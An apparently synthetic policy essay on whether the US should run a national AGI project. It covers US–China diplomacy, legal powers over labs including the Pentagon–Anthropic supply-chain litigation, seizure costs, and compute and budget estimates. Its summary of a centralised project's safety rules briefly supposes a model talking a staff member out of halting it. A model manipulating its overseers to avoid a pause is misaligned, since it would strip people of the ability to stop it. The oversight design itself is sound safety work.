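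The US government could explain an incident to Beijing, call off an operation or offer something in return for restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how dangerous slow communication could be. Companies can't sign arms treaties, and Beijing would have little reason to trust a lab's promise about how the US military will behave.

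Governments can negotiate many agreements on AI without running the labs. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, while private companies were building the leading American models. A limit on AI development would be harder to negotiate, because Washington would need the power to enforce it on every lab. A single state project might make enforcement easier, but a law that binds private companies could have the same effect.

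Some methods of checking an agreement would also work regardless of who owned the labs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how controls built into chips might support promises between states. For example, a country could promise that its AI development won't significantly change the balance of power, or at least won't threaten another country's nuclear deterrent. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, propose a "cartel" of states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. This would address the cause of the security dilemma that Jervis described, while a national project that did civilian and military work on the same machines would make the dilemma worse.

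Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests combining restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. A government project could fit this approach if it accepted inspections and limits from the start. A public promise to beat China would be much harder to reconcile with this approach.

### How Beijing has reacted so far

Beijing has responded calmly to recent American moves on superintelligence. When the Trump administration began using "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In October, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. Xinhua, China's state news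 agency, reported it in a single neutral sentence in *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao was more critical of the new name but did not treat it as a military threat. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports Jiang's argument that changing the name does nothing to fix AI's economic weaknesses. For example, productivity gains have stayed mostly within the technology sector despite enormous spending.

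These reactions are weak evidence of how China would respond to a national AGI project. The task force coordinates federal work on AI but does not run the labs, and diplomats' statements reveal little about military planning. Beijing responded much more sharply when American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies. It may care more about measures that hurt Chinese companies than about the names Washington gives its policies.

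Diplomacy may also partly explain the calm tone. The foreign ministry made its statement just after a summit where the two presidents discussed AI in depth. On 26 September the governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session due in November. Washington could use those talks to explain the purpose of a state project, and what limits it would accept, before announcing one.

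## What can the US government already compel a lab to do?

An American president could offer China limits on AI development only if the US government could hold American labs to them. The government can already demand information from a lab, put its own orders ahead of other customers' and stop a model from leaving the country. It has no clear power to decide what a lab trains. With enough money it could buy or seize a lab, but a president who seized one without Congress's approval would probably lose in court.

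### Questions and priority orders

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War, and most of it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. As it stood in early 2026, its mildest power let the government make companies answer questions and open their records when it needed the information for national defence. In October 2023 President Biden used this power in an executive order covering AI labs. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to report the training run, the results of its safety tests and how it protected the weights. Critics objected that Biden was using a law about industrial supplies to regulate software, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court had ruled on this. A later president could bring back the reporting requirement in the same way, though a lab that reported an alarming test result could still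 carry on training.

The act also lets the government place "rated" orders, which a company generally has to accept and fill before its other orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies, but presidents have also used the power in emergencies. In January 2001 President Clinton ordered gas companies to keep supplying a Californian utility that looked unable to pay its bills, and in March 2020 President Trump used the act to make General Motors build ventilators.

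Computing power would be fairly easy to order in this way, because cloud companies already sell it by the hour. The president can also allocate scarce materials and facilities, though presidents have rarely done so since the Cold War. A government that wanted to concentrate the country's chips on one project might try allocation first.

It is much less clear that a rated order could force a lab to change its model. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier turn down a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. A lab could argue that its rules on use are regular terms of sale, and that a model without safeguards is an item it doesn't supply. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and payment. No court has decided between these readings for an AI model.

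The Defense Production Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use it to make researchers stay in their jobs. Another part of the act protects companies from antitrust suits when they coordinate under a government-sponsored agreement. This protection doesn't compel labs to do anything, but it could help labs that wanted to slow down together.

### "All lawful uses"

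As a customer, the government can write almost any terms into its contracts, but a supplier that dislikes them can sell to someone else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the main test so far of how much pressure officials can put on a supplier that refuses.

The Pentagon had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to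 do and had no technical way to enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

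Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead invoke the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

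Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

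Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from other companies' fear of losing their own military work, rather than from the lost contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The Pentagon never carried out the DPA threat, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The Pentagon might have had a better case than usual, because the disputed limits were promises in a contract. The military already had the model, so Anthropic would not have had to build anything new. An order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend, and the company could argue that the order violated the First Amendment by compelling speech.

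### Two courts, opposite rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Someone may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
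| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both bans | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

The appeals court accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the court gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon buys AI "during an active military conflict". After the ruling, contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported, but other agencies could still use it because of the San Francisco injunction.

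In August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's entire reasoning was in four pages by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the military had installed it. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

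A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force and Judge Lin's ruling did not cover it, so his statement did not contradict the ruling.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that had persuaded Judge Lin.

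The two courts' findings about the technology may be compatible. A model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, even after the developer has lost access to it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. So the Pentagon had a legitimate worry about reliability, although the limits it disputed were in the contract rather than in the model.

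The disagreement about the law is sharper. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

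The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable policy argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thinks the August judgment ignored the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Commanders do need to know what a system will do, but the Pentagon could have addressed that by buying from another supplier, and a supplier that states its limits openly is quite different from one that hides a flaw.

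Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's article appeared.

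If the September ruling stands, it lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers, but Anthropic never had to provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms. A lab with less money or more military business might give in to the threat of exclusion alone. Because several labs make comparable models, the Pentagon could also turn to a willing supplier instead of forcing an unwilling one. The wider argument about safety and abuse of power includes whether a government that uses these powers to punish critics should have more control over AI.

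### Secrecy and exports

The government can classify information only if it owns, produces or controls that information, so it can't declare a private lab's research secret. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about it even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

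No such law covers AI. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but a lab can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. Labs mostly come under secrecy rules by agreeing to them, usually to win classified work.

Export controls are much more powerful. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send technology abroad, or to share it with many foreign citizens inside the United States. It can impose the requirement by writing to a single company, as it did in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models. The law exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review, which makes the controls quick to use and hard to challenge.

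Export licensing rules can't make a lab give the Pentagon a model, train a different one or add a safeguard, although officials could demand such things in return for a licence. They also can't recall an open-weight model, because they generally exempt software already available to the public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but exempting open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

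The First Amendment may also limit these controls. In 2000, in a case about publishing encryption software, a federal appeals court ruled that it protects computer source code. No court has settled whether that protection extends to model weights, which aren't written by a person and which few people could interpret.

### A share of the profits

In June 2026 the White House was discussing whether the public should own part of the labs. President Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government. An investment fund would hold the shares and might pay dividends to American households. Officials had reportedly discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year.

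The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders had some ideas on economics that "aren't that far apart". But a government can share in a company's profits without controlling it, and vice versa.

Two deals in 2025 gave the government different amounts of control over companies. In August it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had already awarded, and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. In June it had received a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. The Commerce Department has since used grants to acquire shares in other companies. In May 2026 it agreed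 to give $2.013 billion to nine quantum computing companies in exchange for equity, including a reported 1% stake in the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries.

A donated stake in OpenAI would probably resemble the Intel deal. Even a 50% stake might not give the government control or let it appoint any directors, because a nonprofit that owns only 26% of OpenAI can appoint the entire board. The stake would also give the government a financial reason to want the labs to sell more AI, which could make it reluctant to order them to slow down.

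The government can accept shares as a gift, or bargain for them with grants, loans or permits. It would need a new law to make a healthy company hand over half its shares, and shareholders would argue that it owed them compensation. Companies in financial trouble have less choice. In September 2008 the insurer AIG was close to collapse, and the government got 79.9% of it in return for an $85 billion loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers but awarded the shareholders nothing, because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later dismissed their claim on other grounds. If investors lost confidence in AI and a lab ran out of money, the government might gain control of it by offering a similar loan in exchange for shares.

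### Seizing a lab

The government can take almost any private property, including land, patents and company shares, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to do so for a public use and pay "just compensation". The president may also need permission from Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without it.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would cause a shortage of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

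Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found that the president's command of the armed forces did not include the power to take private property to keep factories open. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes and decided against it. It had passed some narrower seizure laws, including part of the original DPA, but the government told the court that the DPA's procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency.

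Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress approves, uncertain when Congress is silent and weakest when the president defies its wishes. A president who seized an AI lab on national security grounds would probably be in one of the weaker positions. The DPA's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A provision of the 1948 Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. Government lawyers might try to use this provision, but it was written for "articles or materials", and they would have to persuade a court that this includes an AI model.

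A seizure that Congress had authorised would have a much stronger legal basis. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways under a law passed the year before. The government ran them for 26 months, and Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their recent earnings. A fair payment for a frontier lab would be harder to set, because most of its value depends on the future profits investors expect.

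*Youngstown* gives companies less protection against measures milder than seizure. Presidents have much more freedom to stop buying a company's products than to take the company. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, although she blocked the order on other grounds.

The steel companies got their mills back in eight weeks. If the government held a lab for that long, it could copy the model weights, and returning the company would not undo whatever the government had done with the copy. A lab's owners would therefore need a court to act within days. In the Anthropic case, the San Francisco court took 17 days to issue its injunction, long enough for the government to have copied a model many times.

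### What would control cost?

If Congress did authorise a seizure, the price would depend on which shares the government took. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) illustrates this with a company that has 100 million shares, each worth $2 and carrying one vote. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still have enough votes to replace the board.

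In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that price, a 51% stake would cost $714 billion, more than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026.

But in Anthropic's case, even $714 billion would not buy control. The company plans to put control in two special shares. A trust will hold the Class T share, which lets it appoint most of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold the Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes. Neither gives its holder any claim on the company's economic value. If the ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9% of the votes equally, the options look like this:

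| What the government takes | Cost at the target valuation | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 51% of the ordinary shares | $714 billion | About 25% |
| All the ordinary shares | $1.4 trillion | 49.9% |
| The two special shares | Unclear | At least 50.1%, plus the power to appoint most of the board |

The special shares are the obvious target, and Porcaro thinks they might be "downright affordable". Courts usually base compensation on what the owner has lost, not on what the government has gained, and the trust and the founders' company would lose control but no right to profits. Ordinary shareholders might also have a weak claim, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors can put its mission ahead of profits, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

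A court might still reject this route or make it expensive. Porcaro expects judges to be sceptical of such a novel method, and shareholders would have good arguments against it. They accepted the risk that a trust might sacrifice profits to Anthropic's mission, which is different from the risk that the government might turn the company into a weapons laboratory. If the government stopped selling Claude to the public, the shares could lose most of their value, and shareholders could argue that the government had in effect taken the whole company. A judge might also conclude that the government had chosen the two special shares mainly to avoid paying for what it really wanted.

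Control is also worth something even if it brings no dividends. If a court decided that control accounted for 20% of the company's value (an invented figure), the government would owe $280 billion, which is much less than $714 billion but still a large sum.

The government might find it cheaper to take a copy of the model weights than to take over the company. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably have to pay for the copy. But Anthropic would still have its own copy and its customers, so its loss might be fairly small. The government would then own a model that the lab might surpass within months. It would need the researchers to build the next one, but no power described here could make them stay, and Porcaro warns that they could leave if the government seized control of their company.

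## What would a national AGI project look like, and would it be faster?

Supporters of a national AGI project often invoke the Manhattan Project, but their plans range from a secret laboratory under military command to guaranteed purchases from private companies. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Owner | Funder | Decision-maker | Secrecy | Role of allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret central project (Manhattan) | Government | Congress | Military command | Very high | Small; Britain and Canada sent scientists in the 1940s |
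| Apollo-style programme | Government and contractors | Congress | Civilian agency | Low | Open to cooperation |
| Operation Warp Speed | Companies | Government, through advance purchases | Companies, working to official targets | Ordinary trade secrets | Possible partners |
| Defence contract | One company, with the product going to the government | Government | Officials set requirements | High | Possible customers |
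| Allied partnership | Governments and companies | Allies, companies and investors | Mainly Washington | High, but partners know about large training runs | Supply money, chips and staff |

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat now at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue for a public, civilian programme on the Apollo model. They think a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI and would start a race to build infrastructure, which China is good at. Their programme would fund research that companies neglect, expand the electricity supply and help small businesses adopt AI. Most of this would help Americans use AI rather than make AGI arrive sooner.

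Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, backed several competing vaccines in case some failed. In July 2020 the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine, which they did that December, seven months after the programme began. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes a similar partnership in which the government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and protect labs from spies. Laye is certain that this could produce AI that speeds up AI research tenfold within a year, but gives no calculation. Guaranteed purchases would matter less for AI, because the labs already have paying customers. There is also no agreed test for AGI, whereas regulators could test whether a vaccine worked.

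*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an allied partnership loosely modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The United States would make the main decisions and host the data centres. Allies would contribute money and resources that America needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories and cheap Canadian electricity. The partners would start with one pilot training run and expand if it went well. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership, which would pass them on to licensed companies when the next generation arrived. Companies could then no longer train the largest models independently, even without a ban.

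This design would be slow to start. By the time the allies had agreed on a plan, companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership would have to wait for the next. Belfield ranks it less feasible than private development or a purely American state project.

SCSP wants several parallel programmes and thinks the government could afford them because AGI does not depend on hardware alone. Its memo also proposes a national bank to offer cheap loans and guarantees for AGI infrastructure. Several programmes would support more approaches than a single project, but at today's prices for computing power the government probably could not afford more than one at the frontier.

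A government might also take over labs to rescue them. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control if investors abandon them. This could speed up progress even if the government ran the labs less efficiently than their present owners, because the research might otherwise stop.

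### Which design would Washington choose?

Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy who would first build an AI that speeds up research on algorithms tenfold. They counted a project as government-led only if officials both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. Assuming that someone in the United States builds such an AI by 2035, the group gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would be first. That 34% breaks down as follows:

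- a consortium of several labs, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government lab, 4%
- a company nationalised partway through, 4%
- a company compelled by law, 3%

Participants favoured a consortium partly because officials would not have to pick a winner. They thought government labs were too far behind in chips and talent. But they were very unsure about the overall figure, with 90% ranges that averaged 11% to 61%. A three-hour workshop barely changed their minds.

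The organisers also showed them 35 past American innovations. The government led 78% of the megaprojects on the list but only 23% of the AI breakthroughs. The list helps predict what Washington might do, but it can't show that state projects are faster, because it leaves out projects that produced nothing.

Washington may never choose a design for a national project. Some researchers instead expect "soft nationalisation", in which officials gradually add controls such as inspectors inside labs, seats on company boards and approval for large training runs. Eventually they could direct much of the labs' work without owning them. The export order, the supply-chain designation and the talks about government shares in 2026 look more like soft nationalisation than a Manhattan Project. This approach avoids the disruption of merging the labs, but it leaves chips and researchers divided among rival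 companies, so it offers little gain in speed.

### Inside a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out how a single government project might work, without taking a position on whether there should be one. From the chips to the finished model, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Pool the compute.** The government uses the Defense Production Act to direct advanced chips to the project. Companies can't get enough of them for frontier training, so the effect is close to a ban even if nobody nationalises a lab. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this without new approval from Congress or the courts.
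2. **Get permission to train.** Before a large training run, the technical team gives a board of experts a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. The run goes ahead only if a supermajority of the board agrees.
3. **Report during training.** Staff report every quarter, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever the model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings go straight to the board and the White House.
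4. **Pause if necessary.** Any member of the technical staff can demand an immediate halt. A designated colleague carries it out, and has no contact with the model while on duty, so that the model can't talk them out of it. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board has the final say. The president can also order a halt.
5. **Vote again.** The board must approve the model after its initial training, before staff use it for research, and whenever it is to get access to more systems, data or computing power.

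Congress would give the board its legal authority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members much like those of the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president chooses up to five members for that board, with no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. The AGI board would judge only technical safety, and elected leaders would decide how to use the AI. One team would audit the project's safety work, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each vote. A separate office would provide intelligence on China, because the people building AGI might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.

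These checks would take time. Suppose each vote takes two weeks and work on the model stops during the vote. Four votes would add eight weeks to each model, so a project that trained two models a year would lose almost a third of the year. The project would also limit how much its own AI could speed up research, so that people could keep up with checking it. That limit could slow the project far more than the votes, because AI-assisted research is the main reason to expect very rapid progress.

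Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and accepts that following these rules would in effect delay AGI until researchers learn how to write one. A government that wanted a national project to go faster would therefore be tempted to weaken the rules.

### What would a Manhattan-sized budget buy?

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4% of American GDP in a single year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put NASA's whole budget at the Apollo peak at about 0.8%. The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year in 2026, which gives these sums:

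| Spending in one year | Share of GDP | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| Apollo programme at its peak | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| All of NASA at the Apollo peak | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| Planned 2026 investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2.0% | $650 billion |

Even if only half of the companies' figure were for AI in the United States, it would still exceed NASA's peak share.

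The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $34 billion in 2026 dollars. The four companies plan to spend that much in less than three weeks. Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society calculates that the entire effort to reach the Moon took a share of the economy equal to $717 billion in 2020. The same share of today's larger economy would be about $1.1 trillion, or 20 months of the companies' planned spending.

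The US government could afford $128 billion a year, which is less than 2% of its annual spending, compared with 2.2% for Apollo at its peak. But if the money only added to what companies already spend, it would raise the total by about a fifth, and some of it would just push up prices because chip factories can't expand quickly. Even if computing power also rose by a fifth, the gain would equal less than a month of progress, assuming effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

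In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and roughly two years ahead of the trend. They reached the figure in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Pooling most of the country's AI chips, which they expected to equal 27 million Nvidia H100s, would allow 3 × 10^29.

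The $244 billion, which seemed enormous in 2025, is less than 40% of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. A state project could now reach that scale mainly by taking charge of chips that companies would have bought anyway.

### How much time would pooling save?

Berg and Ho think that pooling the labs' chips would give the largest project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have. This would bring larger training runs forward by about a year, even without new money. The gain in overall progress would be smaller, because part of each year's progress comes from better algorithms anyway. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a project with four to five times as many chips gains about seven months.

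Private companies would soon reach the same scale. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have enough computing power for more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. In 100 days, the site could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, a thirteenth of the national run. At the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, a private lab would catch up a little under two years later.

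The leaders of a national project might not want to use its chips for one enormous run, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies have had to divide their computing power between the initial training of a model, later training and serving users. They have also lacked enough chips in one place to do much larger initial runs efficiently. Pooling chips would help with both problems. But Berg and Ho warn that very large runs need a series of smaller experiments first, and adding chips doesn't always make these finish sooner.

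Researchers who shared their results would also waste less effort repeating one another's work. Suppose four labs each run 100 experiments, and 50 of those are the same at every lab. Together they test 250 different ideas, while a single project with the same resources could test 400. But some duplication is useful. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work best.

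The national training run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and power plants above three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think the government could get the power in time by giving the project first claim on gas-fired plants that are already planned. The government could do the same for a private data centre, though.

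### What would slow a project down?

The delays from a merger could cancel the seven months gained from pooling. If the merger halved the pace of research, the gain would be gone in 14 months. If it slowed research by 20%, the gain would last nearly three years. Whether a national project is faster depends on how much the merger slows research and how long the race lasts.

Pay would be an immediate problem. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, while top AI researchers earn millions. The government could avoid the scale by using contractors, as it does at Los Alamos. But much of the labs' pay is in shares, as Belfield points out, and those are valuable only if the companies can profit from AI. The government would have to find another way to reward people who had expected to become very rich, or rely on their sense of duty.

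Belfield also expects the strictest security to slow research and make it much harder to hire and keep staff. Researchers might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones or familiar messaging software, and answer questions about their finances, sex lives and drug use. A top-secret clearance can take more than six months, almost as much time as pooling would save in total. Officials could speed up the vetting or let people start on less sensitive work, but foreign researchers might never qualify.

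The rival labs would also have to combine chips and software they developed separately. In one encouraging precedent, Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and announced their first joint Gemini model that December. But these labs already had the same owner and used the same kinds of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder to merge, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor.

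A project that stopped selling AI would lose revenue and the information that labs get from watching customers use their models. It might also frighten investors. If the takeover caused the four companies to cut their investment by more than a fifth, a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project's would not make up the difference.

The government may also be worse at running large technical projects than it was in the 1960s. About a fifth of NASA's employees left in 2025, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. Nearly half of its employees say their teams have become worse at meeting deadlines. NASA is now recruiting engineers from industry, but only for two-year terms. In 2004 President George W. Bush announced a plan to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020, but none have landed yet.

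### What past crash programmes show

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both fast. General Groves took charge of the bomb project in September 1942, and his team tested the first bomb less than three years later. President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. But no company would have built an atomic bomb or gone to the Moon without the government, so we can't infer from these projects whether the state would have beaten private competitors. An AGI project would have to go faster than companies that are already spending more than either programme did.

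The Manhattan Project shows how central control can save time when a plan fails. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that their simplest design for a plutonium bomb would not work, because the plutonium from their reactors would start a chain reaction too early. Oppenheimer quickly reorganised the laboratory around a different design, which it tested within a year. Separate companies might have been slower to give up their own designs, although AI labs often copy one another's successful methods within months.

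Haste can also cause delays. In January 1967 a fire during a test killed three Apollo astronauts, and NASA launched no crews for about 20 months. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline, but an AGI project with a lead of only a few months would lose that lead in a similar interruption.

The Congressional Research Service notes that federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s cost more than the Manhattan Project and Apollo programme but is generally seen as less successful. In 1980, as part of an especially ambitious effort, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. Oil prices fell, the fuels could not compete, and Congress abolished the corporation within six years. The Army and NASA did not need to worry about market prices, because the government was their only customer. Neither would an AGI project with a purely military purpose,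 but one meant to strengthen the economy would have to make something people wanted to buy.

Japan tried something closer to a national AI project in 1982, when its trade ministry brought together researchers from competing electronics companies to build a new generation of computers for AI. The project spent about $400 million over ten years on machines designed for logical reasoning. Ordinary commercial computers improved faster, and the special machines found few users. An American project that committed to one approach could fail in the same way, and if it had absorbed all the leading labs, no American competitor would be left to try something else.

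Defence contracts and consortia have had mixed results. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 in 2001, but the first American squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. In 1987 American chipmakers formed a research consortium called Sematech, and the Pentagon paid about half the cost. Its members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods, so it concentrated on helping the companies that supplied their equipment. AI labs might be as unwilling to share their secrets unless the government merged them completely.

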